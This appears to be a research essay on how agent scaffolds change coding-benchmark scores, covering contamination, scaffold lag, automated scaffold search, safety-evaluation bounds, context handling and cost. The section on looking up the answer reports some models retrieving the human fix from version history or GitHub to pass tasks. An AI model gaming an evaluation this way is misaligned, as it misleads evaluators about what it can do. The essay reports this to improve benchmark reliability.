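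Scores can depend heavily on the benchmark's tasks. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) collected newer issues from 93 projects and ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands with identical settings on these and on SWE-bench Verified. It resolved 43.2% of Verified and 19.25% of the new tasks. The comparison can't separate contamination from difficulty, since the human fixes in the new set average over 100 lines. The agent did somewhat better on new issues from SWE-bench's own projects (22.96%) than on the others (18.89%), although SWE-bench's projects are larger. OpenHands and SWE-agent tied at 17.67% on a 300-task subset, but the comparison didn't include a minimal scaffold.

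Some developers now try to remove the effect from their own scores. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening Verified, Pro and a multilingual version for tasks that show signs of memorisation, and leaving those tasks out of the headline figures. These scores are not directly comparable with leaderboard scores for a plain loop on all the tasks, so subtracting one from the other could create a gap or hide one.

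### Passing the tests and being merged

The resolved rate also gives full marks to any patch that passes the tests, so two scaffolds can score the same even if one writes much better code. In March 2026 METR measured how much the tests miss. It asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI agents as if they were real pull requests, without telling them who had written each one.

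METR found that maintainers would have merged only about half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had actually merged. On average, the models scored 24.2 points lower when METR counted merges instead of passed tests. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke other code, and others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 was noticeably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

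METR does not regard this as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. Prompting and review steps are parts of a scaffold, so a scaffold that made the model follow a project's conventions could raise the merge rate without changing the resolved rate. METR took all its patches from Epoch AI's scaffold, so its results don't show whether other scaffolds do better.

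The study's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed Verified's tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a patch they would have merged. This small sample suggests that overly strict tests seldom make an agent lose a point, and that the benchmark's ceiling in 2025 was nearer 100% than 83.6%. But the maintainers also turned down a third of the human fixes, so they may have rejected some patches that were correct but untidy.

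## Does slow scaffold development distort the trend?

The UK AI Security Institute also named slow scaffold development as a possible cause of the convergence. An evaluator can run a new model in a minimal scaffold on the day of its release, but a scaffold fitted to that model comes weeks or months later, because developers first have to study failed runs, revise the prompts and tools, and test again. During this scaffold lag, the best agent may still be running an older model, so the new model's score in a minimal scaffold moves closer to the best agent's score.

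*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) argues that the best scaffold differs from model to model, and that developers who adapt scaffolds by hand can't keep up with new models.

### How a lag can close the gap

In an invented example, each new model scores 8 points more than the last in a minimal scaffold, a plain loop. A fitted scaffold always adds 20 points and takes four months to build, and until it is ready people run the model only in the plain loop. Model A came out in January 2024 and scored 30% in the plain loop. New models follow every six months until January 2025, then every two months, with the last in July 2025.

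| Date | What happens | Best minimal scaffold | Best agent | Frontier gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | B comes out | 38% | 50% (A) | 12 points |
| November 2024 | B gets its scaffold | 38% | 58% (B) | 20 points |
| January 2025 | C comes out | 46% | 58% (B) | 12 points |
| March 2025 | D comes out | 54% | 58% (B) | 4 points |
| May 2025 | E comes out, C gets its scaffold | 62% | 66% (C) | 4 points |
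| July 2025 | F comes out, D gets its scaffold | 70% | 74% (D) | 4 points |
| November 2025 | F gets its scaffold | 70% | 90% (F) | 20 points |

The frontier gap falls from 20 points to 4 even though a scaffold adds 20 points to every model throughout. The gap widens again once the scaffold builders catch up.

If the best minimal score rises by $g$ points a month, and a fitted scaffold adds $b$ points after a lag of $L$ months, the frontier gap averages about

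$$F \approx b - gL .$$

In the example, this gives 14.7 points for the second half of 2024 and 4 points for the spring of 2025. A constant lag makes the gap smaller than $b$ but doesn't shrink it over time. For the lag to do that, models have to improve faster or scaffold builders have to become slower.

Models improved faster in 2025. The best score with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold rose from 26.9% in June 2024 to 34.2% in December, or 1.2 points a month. The best score with mini-SWE-agent rose from 52.8% in February 2025 to 76.8% in November, or 2.7 points a month. With a lag of three months, that acceleration would have narrowed the gap by about 4 points.

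The actual narrowing was much larger, at about 24 points in the reconstruction that changes loops partway and 11.5 points by the spring of 2025 when measured against "SWE-agent + tools". The lag would have to be about 16 months to produce all of the first narrowing and about 8 months to produce all of the second. Even these estimates are too low, because general scaffolds such as OpenHands can run a new model immediately, if not at its best.

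The effect also depends on how a chart dates its agents. According to the Institute's notes, the time axes in its report show when each model first came out. If the chart places an agent at its model's release date, a scaffold that arrives four months after the model raises the score plotted at that earlier date. Drawn this way in July 2025, the invented example shows a steady gap of 20 points up to model D, then 12 points at E and 4 at F. Every edition of such a chart would show the gap narrowing for the newest models, and the next edition would erase that narrowing. The chart's caption refers to the best scaffold "at that time", which suggests the Institute dated agents by their scaffolds instead, but the two notes are hard to reconcile.

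### Do scores keep rising after release?

If scaffold lag matters, a model's best score should keep rising after its release as builders learn to use it. For each model, the table compares the single-attempt score that Anthropic reported at release with the best result that anyone else published in the following months.

| Model | Anthropic's score at release | Best later score by others | Rise |
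|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 49.0% | 62.2% (by February 2025) | 13.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 72.7% | 76.8% (August 2025) | 4.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 80.9% | 79.2% (by the end of 2025) | none |

The software company EPAM achieved the August 2025 score, as reported in *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026), a study of who submits to the SWE-bench leaderboards. In June, the start-up Refact.ai had reached 74.4% by combining Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenAI's o4-mini.

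The prediction holds well for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Liu and colleagues found three submissions of one EPAM scaffold that listed this model, and they resolved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks (39.6%, 55.4% and 62.8%). But Anthropic released two versions of the model in 2024 and the label covers both, so the newer version may account for some of the rise.

The later rises are smaller, and the ceiling explains only part of the difference. Other developers raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release score by 0.54 in log-odds and Claude Sonnet 4's by 0.22. If slow scaffold development were hiding a large, constant benefit, the two gains would be similar. The 4.1-point gain for Claude Sonnet 4 is also weak evidence, because submissions with the same scaffold and model at different dates differ by a median of 5.4 points.

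Anthropic's own runs with several attempts are also evidence against the lag. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 80.2% in such runs on the day of its release. None of the 134 submissions that Liu and colleagues collected for Verified has reached that score, and the best two scored 79.2%. Anthropic had worked with the model before anyone else could, so the strongest scaffolded result for this model came first.

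The evidence for Claude Opus 4.5 is the weakest of the three. Its best external score stayed below Anthropic's, but by then few teams were still submitting results.

### The line of external agents runs out

Martinez and Franch describe a leaderboard that was easy to join. Teams submitted their results in a pull request with a file describing their system. Entrants ranged from universities to start-ups and companies such as Amazon and Google. Verified grew from 41 entries in mid-November 2024 to 133 by 18 September 2025, or about nine a month. Companies accounted for 74 of the 133.

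Ten months later, Liu and colleagues counted 134 submissions with published task-by-task results, all from 2025 or earlier. New submissions had almost stopped, although at least the top two entries are new, since the best score in September was 76.8%. The two counts use slightly different rules.

Several things may have contributed to the decline in submissions. Many entries advertise a product, and a company gains little from a high score on a benchmark that the leading laboratories have abandoned. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, but submissions had largely stopped by then. The SWE-bench website also now shows the bash-only results for Verified by default, and readers have to select the other agents from a menu. If the maintainers also tightened the rules on who may submit, that would look the same in the submission counts as a loss of interest.

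Independent evaluators have not supplied the missing data. Of the 88 results on Vals AI's SWE-bench leaderboard, 84 come from mini-SWE-agent and three use the model developer's own scaffold. The remaining result is the only one from an external scaffold, a coding agent from the company Factory. With GPT-5.5, it resolved 76.2% of tasks, compared with 76.4% for Codex and 82.6% for mini-SWE-agent.

Extending the Institute's chart into 2026 with these sources would give a misleading frontier gap of minus 17.8 points, with the best submitted agent at 79.2% and the best model in a minimal scaffold at 97.0%. Most of that difference arises because nobody has submitted an elaborate agent built on a 2026 model.

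The Institute's own chart covers models released up to October 2025, before this became a problem. Teams were still submitting frequently in September. In August 2025, EPAM's 76.8% was 9.2 points above the best mini-SWE-agent score at the time, Claude Opus 4's 67.6%. By the end of the year, the best submission led Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent by 2.4 points. So the gap narrowed while teams were still regularly submitting results from other scaffolds.

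The move to native scaffolds could also have lowered that line, because the Institute counts only externally developed scaffolds and would miss the strongest agents if they now come from the model developers. The effect was small in 2025. Anthropic's 80.9% with Claude Opus 4.5 is 1.7 points above the best submission, and its 80.2% with Claude Sonnet 4 was 3.4 points above the best external result of that August.

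### Searching for a better scaffold automatically

A leaderboard's history includes only the scaffolds that builders happened to try. To find out whether a model could do better in a scaffold that nobody has built, researchers have begun using AI agents to build new ones. Two such projects appeared in the spring of 2026, each within about two months of the release of the main model it used. Both tested their scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks in areas from software engineering to data science.

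Lin and colleagues started from a scaffold with a single shell tool and left the model, GPT-5.4, unchanged. They split the scaffold into seven kinds of component, each stored as files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that runs between the model's steps), skills, sub-agents and long-term memory. Each round of the search goes as follows:

1. The model attempts all 89 tasks at least twice in the current scaffold.
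2. The system checks the previous round's edits against the new results and undoes those that didn't work.
3. A debugging agent reads the records of the runs, writes a report on why each task failed or succeeded, and summarises the reports.
4. An editing agent changes the scaffold. For every edit, it records the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.

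The editing agent can't change the grading program, the model or the reasoning budget, so it can't raise the score that way. GPT-5.4 fills all three roles.

After ten rounds (about 32 hours), the pass rate had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's Codex, a scaffold built by people, scored 71.9% with the same model, only 2.2 points more than the bare shell tool. Lin and colleagues then tested individual components of the final scaffold in the original one. The long-term memory, which holds 12 lessons from earlier failures, raised the score by 5.6 points. The new shell tool raised it by 3.3 points and the middleware by 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered it by 2.3.

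The editing agent predicted improvements better than damage. About a third of the tasks it expected to fix were fixed, five times the rate for random guesses. Only 12% of the tasks it thought an edit might break did break, about twice the random rate.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the searching agent more freedom. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, works in a folder that holds the source code, scores and full run records of every scaffold tried so far. In each round, it reads whichever files it chooses (a median of 82 in the most demanding setting) and writes new scaffolds. The system tests them and adds the results to the folder. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds.

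On Terminal-Bench 2, Lee and colleagues started their search from two strong open scaffolds. With Claude Opus 4.6, the search reached 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for the better of the two, Terminus-KIRA. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it reached 37.6%, compared with 33.7%. ForgeCode, a scaffold built by people, scores higher with Opus 4.6 on the public leaderboard (81.8%), but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from the published code.

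### Do the gains carry over?

Both projects searched and scored on the same 89 tasks, which makes the gains look larger than they are. Lin and colleagues report the best scaffold from ten rounds, and luck helps decide which round looks best. Bjarnason and colleagues measured variation between reruns that corresponds to about 2.5 points for the average of two runs on 89 tasks. With that much variation, the best of ten equally good scaffolds would appear almost 4 points better than it is, so as much as half of the 7.3-point gain could come from selection. Lee and colleagues gained 1.7 points with Opus 4.6, which is one and a half tasks, too few to distinguish from luck.

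A scaffold can also overfit the tasks it was built on. Lee and colleagues defend tuning theirs on the benchmark because it is small and expensive, and because other competitors do the same. They read the scaffold's code and searched it for text copied from particular tasks. These checks guard against crude cheating, but not against a general-looking rule that happens to suit the benchmark's 89 tasks.

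They did test on unseen material in other fields. In a text classification experiment, the scaffold found by the search averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, compared with 70.2% for the best earlier method. For mathematics, they searched on 250 olympiad problems with one small model, then tested the result on 200 new problems with that model and four others. Scores were on average 4.7 points higher than without retrieving worked examples, and 1.3 points higher than with a standard keyword search. These gains are modest, and neither test involves an agent working on code.

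Lin and colleagues tested their finished scaffold in two ways, without any further changes.

| Test of the finished scaffold | Shell tool only | Finished scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, on the tasks used in the search | 69.7% | 77.0% | 7.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, same tasks | 51.7% | 61.8% | 10.1 points |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus, same tasks | 56.2% | 62.5% | 6.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, same tasks | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 points |
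| GPT-5.4, on SWE-bench Verified | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.4 points |

The gains carried over to other models on the old tasks, but hardly at all to new tasks with the old model. The gain on Verified was 0.4 points, or two tasks out of 500, although the finished scaffold used 12% fewer tokens. When GPT-5.4 ran on the old tasks at a lower or higher reasoning setting than the one used in the search, the gain fell to 2.3 points. Lin and colleagues attribute this drop to step and time limits that the search had fitted to one setting, but a scaffold selected because it scored well by luck would show the same drop.

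The Verified result is the most relevant to the Institute's chart. GPT-5.4 still failed a quarter of the tasks, and later models have solved most of those, so its score had room to rise. If a fitted scaffold could add much on Verified, some of that gain should have appeared. But the search was not run on Verified, and a search on tasks of that kind might have found a larger gain. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 scored 78.2% with mini-SWE-agent in Vals AI's test, above both figures.

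Weaker models appear to have more headroom. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 10.1 points, which is too much for rerun noise alone to explain. Selection can't have inflated this gain in the same way, because nobody chose the scaffold based on that model's results.

A cleaner design would set some tasks aside for testing. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) lets agents that improve a Terminal-Bench 2 scaffold see only 36 of the 89 tasks and tests the scaffold on the other 53, which have the same mix of difficulty. The smaller test set makes the results less precise, since a 7-point gain on 53 tasks is about four tasks.

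### The plain loop lags too

Minimal scaffolds also improve after a model's release. The models that Epoch AI reran after upgrading its setup on 12 February 2026 scored higher. The models themselves had not changed, so their earlier scores understated what they could do even in a simple loop. Epoch AI does not give the size of the rise on its SWE-bench Verified page, and the upgrade changed the scaffold, environments and token limits together, so the scaffold's share is unknown. The new limits are generous, at 2 million tokens of new text per task and 20 million of text the model has already processed. The scaffold also shows the model its remaining budget after every turn.

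The next day, Epoch AI added the newer versions of the patch and shell tools that OpenAI had introduced for its recent models. Even a scaffold with three tools needs updates for new models.

This kind of lag distorts the trend differently if an evaluator joins old scores from a weaker agent loop to new scores from a better one, because the minimal-scaffold line then rises faster than the models improve and the gap appears to close. Epoch AI avoids this by showing only results from the new version in its default graph.

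### What the lag means for safety testing

Evaluators who look for dangerous abilities often test a model before its release or soon after, when few people have had time to build anything for it. The AI Security Institute sometimes gets access ahead of the public. Suppose it tries the scaffolds in a set $S_0$, and that over the following year other people build a larger set $S$ that includes them. Then

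$$\max_{s\in S_0}R(m,s)\;\le\;\max_{s\in S}R(m,s),$$

so the early result is a lower bound on what the same model $m$ will later achieve on the same tasks. The model's weights need not change for its measured ability to grow.

The Institute also says its own results may underestimate the most that models can do, particularly against a determined attacker, because it often can't fine-tune the models, doesn't use as much computation per task as it could, and doesn't always build a scaffold for the purpose. METR took a similar view of its study of merged patches, in which the agents had one attempt and no feedback.

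The bound applies to the test, not to ability in general. A model that has memorised a benchmark can score higher on it than on new work, and reporting the best of many noisy runs can also inflate the score.

The gap between this lower bound and a model's true capability varies widely. Other developers added 13 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release score within four months, and an automatic search added 10 points to DeepSeek-V4-Flash on familiar tasks but almost nothing to GPT-5.4 on unfamiliar ones. A fixed safety margin based on one of these cases could be badly wrong for another. Using one simple scaffold for every model makes comparisons fairer, but a safety evaluator needs the strongest scaffold it can find for the model being evaluated.

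Automatic search could shorten the wait for better scaffolds. Lin and colleagues ran ten rounds in less than a day and a half without human help, which would fit into a testing period before release. However, those rounds took at least 1,780 task attempts, and an evaluator would need further tasks, kept out of the search, to check whether the gains generalize. If there is no time for that, the evaluator can at least report which scaffolds it tried and how long it worked on them, and repeat the test when better ones appear.

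## Where do scaffolds still change the result?

For the strongest models on SWE-bench Verified, a plain loop now does about as well as an elaborate scaffold. Elsewhere, evaluators still find gaps of 8 to 50 points between two scaffolds running the same model. Such a gap may mean that one scaffold adds something useful, that the other barely works on the task, or that one of them lets the agent look up the answer.

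### Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro

Published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro seem to show a 9.5-point gap between the benchmark's standard scaffold (45.9%) and Claude Code (55.4%), but the higher figure is poorly sourced. Deng and colleagues list the model at 45.89%, plus or minus 3.6 points, on Scale AI's public leaderboard. The 55.4% appears in a chart by the software company Quesma (2026), which marks it as self-reported and cites only Scale AI's leaderboard, where there is no such entry. Anthropic's system card for the model gives different scores, 51.6% with extended thinking and 52.0% without, each averaged over five runs, so the 55.4% is best left out.

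Other teams have run the same model on the 731 public tasks. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports tests by Augment Code, which sells the coding agent Auggie. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran it with the command-line scaffold Terminus-2.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 on Pro | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 45.9% | Deng and colleagues |
| Claude Code | 49.8% | Joobandi |
| Cursor | 50.2% | Joobandi |
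| Terminus-2 | 51.4% | CAIS |
| Auggie | 51.8% | Joobandi |
| Not named | 52.0% | Anthropic |

Claude Code's lead over SWE-agent shrinks to 3.9 points. Auggie leads Claude Code by 2.1 points in a test that Auggie's maker ran. SWE-agent is the outlier, and the other five scores lie within 2.3 points of one another. One of those five comes from a scaffold with only a command line, so a more elaborate scaffold gave this model no measurable gain.

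A larger reported gap shrinks in the same way. Morph, a company that sells tools and model access for coding agents, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex at 56.4% in OpenAI's scaffold and 41.0% in Scale AI's standard one. Joobandi measured 46.5% in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, which reduces the gap from 15.4 points to 5.4.

### Looking up the answer

Some differences between scaffolds on Pro may come from how easily the agent can find the human fix on the test machine. The benchmark's environments contained each project's full version history, including the later fix, and an agent with a shell can search that history and print it. According to Morph, a user reported to the maintainers of mini-SWE-agent in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited this in 21 of 100 tasks. SWE-agent hides the history folder from its file listings, so a model using that scaffold is less likely to come across it.

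This may explain why GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% in mini-SWE-agent on Scale AI's leaderboard but 50.5% in Terminus-2, another command-line scaffold, after CAIS had hidden the history and blocked GitHub. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the same leak in a set of tasks in several programming languages, where removing the later history lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8.0 points. Liu and Han discarded their early runs because DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Unless the evaluator has blocked access to the later history and GitHub, an eight-point gap between two scaffolds may reflect only a difference in that access.

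### Scaffolds that fit badly

*SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a page of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covers 50 tasks drawn at random from Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 34 of them (68%) in SWE-agent and 17 (34%) in a generalist scaffold. That is one of the largest same-model gaps on record for a strong model, but it doesn't measure what an elaborate scaffold adds. In mini-SWE-agent, with only a command line, the same model resolved 68.4% of the full Verified set, about twice its rate in the generalist scaffold.

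Other models' scores on that leaderboard differ even more between scaffolds. OpenAI's o3 scores 46% with one and 0% with another, and GPT-4.1 scores 44% and 2%. Both models can solve nearly half the tasks, so their low scores probably come from a mismatch with the scaffold, for instance in the format it expects for commands or patches.

Zheng and colleagues measured this kind of failure by running OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that connects a model to messaging apps and other tools, with Z.ai's GLM 5.1 on 350 tasks. In the simplest set-up, OpenClaw worked in the test environment and the model wrote out its own patch. It solved 19.3% of the tasks, and 69.1% of its patches could not be applied to the code. When the model instead edited the files and the test program generated the patch from the changes, the success rate rose to 71.2%. The first set-up had solved about 62% of the tasks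 where its patch was usable, so most of the 52-point gap came from formatting. Claude 2 had the same problem with patch formatting in 2023.

A model's training can also make it a poor fit for some scaffolds. CAIS found that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, but for GPT-5.4 the difference was only 4 points. In the same tests, Anthropic's models did not need their own scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, above the 53.4% that Anthropic reports. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's recorded runs scored up to 29 points lower in another, while models without that training varied far less.

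### Seven general-purpose scaffolds

Zheng and colleagues' main experiment compares scaffolds that all work properly. The 350 tasks come from 43 projects in eight groups of programming languages. Every agent got the same prompt, an hour per task and no web access, and the test program collected the patches. Each of the seven scaffolds attempted every task three times with each of three models, for 22,050 attempts in total. The scaffolds were all built for general assistance, unlike dedicated coding products such as Claude Code.

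| Model | Best scaffold | Worst scaffold | Gap | Gap without GenericAgent and its variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 73.1% | 62.9% | 10.2 points | 4.4 points |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 62.8% | 38.5% | 24.3 points | 10.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.7% | 71.5% | 10.2 points | 5.6 points |

Hermes Agent, which keeps a memory and a library of reusable procedures, was the best scaffold for all three models, and GenericAgent, which is designed to save tokens, was the worst. One of the seven scaffolds was a version of GenericAgent that an automatic search had revised on these same tasks, so the last column leaves out both versions. The remaining gap between scaffolds is still larger than the noise between reruns, which is about one point with three runs of 350 tasks.

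The weakest model, Qwen 3.6-flash, depended most on its scaffold. The gap between its best and worst scaffolds is 0.99 in log-odds, which adjust for the models' different score levels, compared with 0.47 for GLM 5.1 and 0.58 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Liu and Han also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, three scaffolds built for code. On their larger set of Verified tasks, the model's scores in these scaffolds were within 2 points of one another, whereas its scores in general-purpose scaffolds varied by 10 points.

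### When the context fills up

A long run can outgrow the model's context window, and a minimal scaffold usually has no way to handle that. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested how much difference handling it makes by comparing two configurations of one scaffold, Yuj. In the control, the model saw the whole history, and the run stopped when the history filled the window, even if the patch was unfinished. Mini-SWE-agent does the same.

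The other configuration began shortening old command outputs once the prompt filled half the context window. It kept the newest four outputs in full and only the beginning and end of older ones, halving the allowed length each time an output's age doubled. In one run on a Django task, it cut an output from 26,684 characters to 512. The scaffold also prompted the model to change its approach when the model repeated a command without making progress, and it blocked a few predictable command mistakes.

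Lewis ran both configurations on 169 Verified tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model with downloadable weights, allowing 480 seconds per task.

| Context window, in tokens | Solved with full history | Solved with shortened history |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

Shortening helped a lot in the smallest window but did not help in the largest. On 316 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, it raised the number solved from 31 to 72 with a 49,152-token window, but with the largest window the control solved 101 and the runs with shortening solved 99. Three other small models also solved more tasks with shortening in the 20,480-token window, including Mistral's Devstral, which went from 22 to 53. Part of the gain comes from doing more work, since the runs with shortening on Verified took about twice as many steps as the ones that stopped when the window was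 full.

A larger context window helped more than the better scaffold. The control solved 59 more tasks with the largest window than with the smallest, and the better scaffold, which shortens the history, recovered 29 of them. Lewis chose the Pro tasks because they require a lot of reading, so the gain across the whole benchmark would be smaller. The experiment also ran each configuration only once per task, and it cannot separate the effect of shortening the history from the effects of the warnings and command checks.

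Two other tests used another small model, Qwen3.8-27B. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, a company's test of its own product, used a window of about 49,000 tokens. The agent solved 27 of 60 long Verified tasks without compression and 35 with it ($p=0.057$). In Liu and Han's experiment, the history overflowed the context window in 11 of 45 mini-SWE-agent attempts at the hardest tasks, and in at most one attempt in Claude Code or OpenCode. Yet mini-SWE-agent solved 17 and 18 tasks in its two runs, close to Claude Code's 19 and 20. Most of the overflows occurred on tasks that the other two scaffolds also failed, which suggests that the model would often have failed those attempts anyway.

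### Strong models on harder tasks

Small windows matter less to the leading models, but some evaluators still report gaps of 8 or 9 points between scaffolds for these models on tasks harder than Verified's. In *SWE-Nexus* (2026), a benchmark that tests 12 models in three scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 37.8% of tasks in Claude Code and 29.7% in OpenCode. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 tied for the lead in the third scaffold, Cline, with 31.2%, so Opus 4.8 scored no higher there. All three scaffolds are full products, so the comparison doesn't show how the models would have scored in a plain loop.

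A scaffold can still help by searching the code better. Joobandi gives an example from Ansible, a program for managing computers, where a fix to password handling belonged in a low-level function. Most agents stopped at the higher-level functions that a text search finds, but Auggie found the right one using its index of the whole project.

*Code Isn't Memory* (2026) tested the same scaffold with and without an index. Over three runs on tasks from Pro and another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 50.4% with the index and 41.9% without it. OpenCode, a good alternative that did not have this index, reached 45.3%, which is 5.1 points below the result with the index. Morph tested its own search tool and found a gain of 2.1 to 2.2 points for every model.

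*Confucius Code Agent* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52.7% on Pro in a new scaffold, compared with 43.6% in SWE-agent. Anthropic reports 52.0% for Opus 4.5, so the paper concludes that a weaker model in a strong scaffold can beat a stronger model. The 0.7-point lead is about five tasks and could easily be chance. The 9.1-point gain over SWE-agent is large, but the developers of a scaffold rarely put as much work into the baseline, and Opus 4.5 also got its lowest score in SWE-agent.

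The highest agent score on Quesma's April 2026 chart of Pro results was 66.5%, compared with the 57.7% reported for GPT-5.4. It came from Blitzy, a platform that sends many agents to study a project, sometimes for days, before any of them writes code. Blitzy paid Quesma for an audit, and Migdał and Grabowski report in *Compare harnesses, not models* that they reran its patches, checked the records for leaked answers and upheld the score. They also ran GPT-5.4 on nine hard tasks that Blitzy had solved and GPT-5.4 had not, and most of its attempts were nearly right but went wrong in the details. The article does not name the models inside Blitzy, so the 8.8-point gap does not show how much a scaffold adds to the same model.

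### A preregistered test outside programming

If scaffolds matter less as models improve, the strongest models should show the smallest gaps between scaffolds. Starace publicly recorded this prediction before comparing a plain ReAct loop with two planning scaffolds on general-assistant questions from the GAIA benchmark. The experiment used 53 questions from the easier Level 1 and 86 from Level 2, with three attempts per question in each scaffold.

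The table gives the gap in points between each model's best and worst scaffolds. Some runs of Anthropic's models crashed because the software could not read an error code from Anthropic's servers, so the Level 2 gap is given twice, once excluding those runs and once counting them as wrong answers.

| Model | Level 1, crashed runs left out | Level 2, crashed runs left out | Level 2, crashed runs counted as wrong |
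|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Among Anthropic's models, the prediction held on the easy questions but failed on the harder ones, where Opus, the strongest Claude model, had the largest gap of all once crashed runs were excluded. Opus's true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points. Almost all its crashes happened in the two planning scaffolds. Excluding those runs inflates the scaffolds' scores if the runs were on difficult questions, while counting them as wrong lowers the scores for failures the scaffolds did not cause. GPT-5.5's 6-point gap may be noise, because the best and worst of three noisy scores would differ even if the scaffolds were equally good.

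The experiment has other weaknesses as a test of scaffolds. The ReAct loop had different tools from the two planning scaffolds. For Opus, both planning scaffolds beat ReAct by nearly the same amount (1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds), as one would expect if the tools mattered more than the type of planning. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned attempts were finished.

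Starace had also switched off the models' built-in reasoning. When Liu and Han did the same with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on hard coding tasks, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. The difference is only a few tasks, but it is in the direction we would expect if a scaffold can make up for missing reasoning.

### Which conditions favour a scaffold effect?

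A poor fit between model and scaffold produces the largest gaps, even for strong models. Sonnet 4.5 lost half its score in the generalist scaffold. Weaker models are more sensitive to the choice of scaffold even when every scaffold works, as with Qwen 3.6-flash here and the small versions of GPT-5.4 on Pro. The main exception is GAIA's harder questions, where the tools also differed. A filling context matters when the window is small for the task, which mostly affects small models and models that people run on their own hardware.

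The evidence that task length itself makes scaffolds matter more is weaker. SWE-Nexus and the Pro results suggest that it does. However, Liu and Han found average differences of only 0.4 to 1.5 points between their three scaffolds across seven models on Verified's 45 hardest tasks, and native scaffolds did not help on SWE-Serve's long tasks. Scaffolds probably matter more on long tasks mainly because these tasks often involve the other conditions, such as a full context window or a search through a large project.

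### What independent tests show about cost

Scaffolds that solve equally many tasks can differ widely in what they cost. In every step, the scaffold sends the model its fixed instructions and tool descriptions, $P$ tokens long, along with the history so far. If each step adds $a$ tokens to the history and nothing shortens it, a run of $n$ steps sends

$$T=nP+a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. Liu and Han measured $P$ at 16,600 tokens for Claude Code, 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. The lightest scaffold is not always the cheapest, because the second term grows with the square of the number of steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps on average and Claude Code 104. For the same $a$, that makes the second term 84% larger, and mini-SWE-agent did use the most tokens.

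The price of repeated text also matters. Developers charge less for input that their servers have already processed, but the discount varies. DeepSeek charges 3.3% of the full price, while Z.ai charges 28.7% for GLM-5.3-Flash. GLM-5.3-Flash's cost per solved task also varied the most between scaffolds, by about threefold.

The Belgian research centre imec found a similar pattern in September 2026 on 64 Pro tasks, measuring the cost of the graphics processors instead of using the developer's prices. According to Morph, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 33 tasks in Codex for $22.80 and 32 in Claude Code for $45.00. Qwen3.8-27B solved 31 in Codex for $9.00 and 33 in Claude Code for $10.26, so the scaffold's effect on cost again depended on the model. Token counts on the repaired version of Pro varied in the same way.

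Spending more did not reliably solve more tasks in Zheng and colleagues' experiment either. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, running the 350 tasks cost $99 in the scaffold ZeroClaw, which solved 266, and $36 in Hermes Agent, which solved 286. GenericAgent solved only 250 but cost $12, about 5 cents per solved task compared with 13 cents for Hermes Agent. In Starace's tests on GAIA's harder questions, a correct answer cost between $0.23 and $1.20, and the cheapest combination, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the scaffold that plans first, was also the most accurate.

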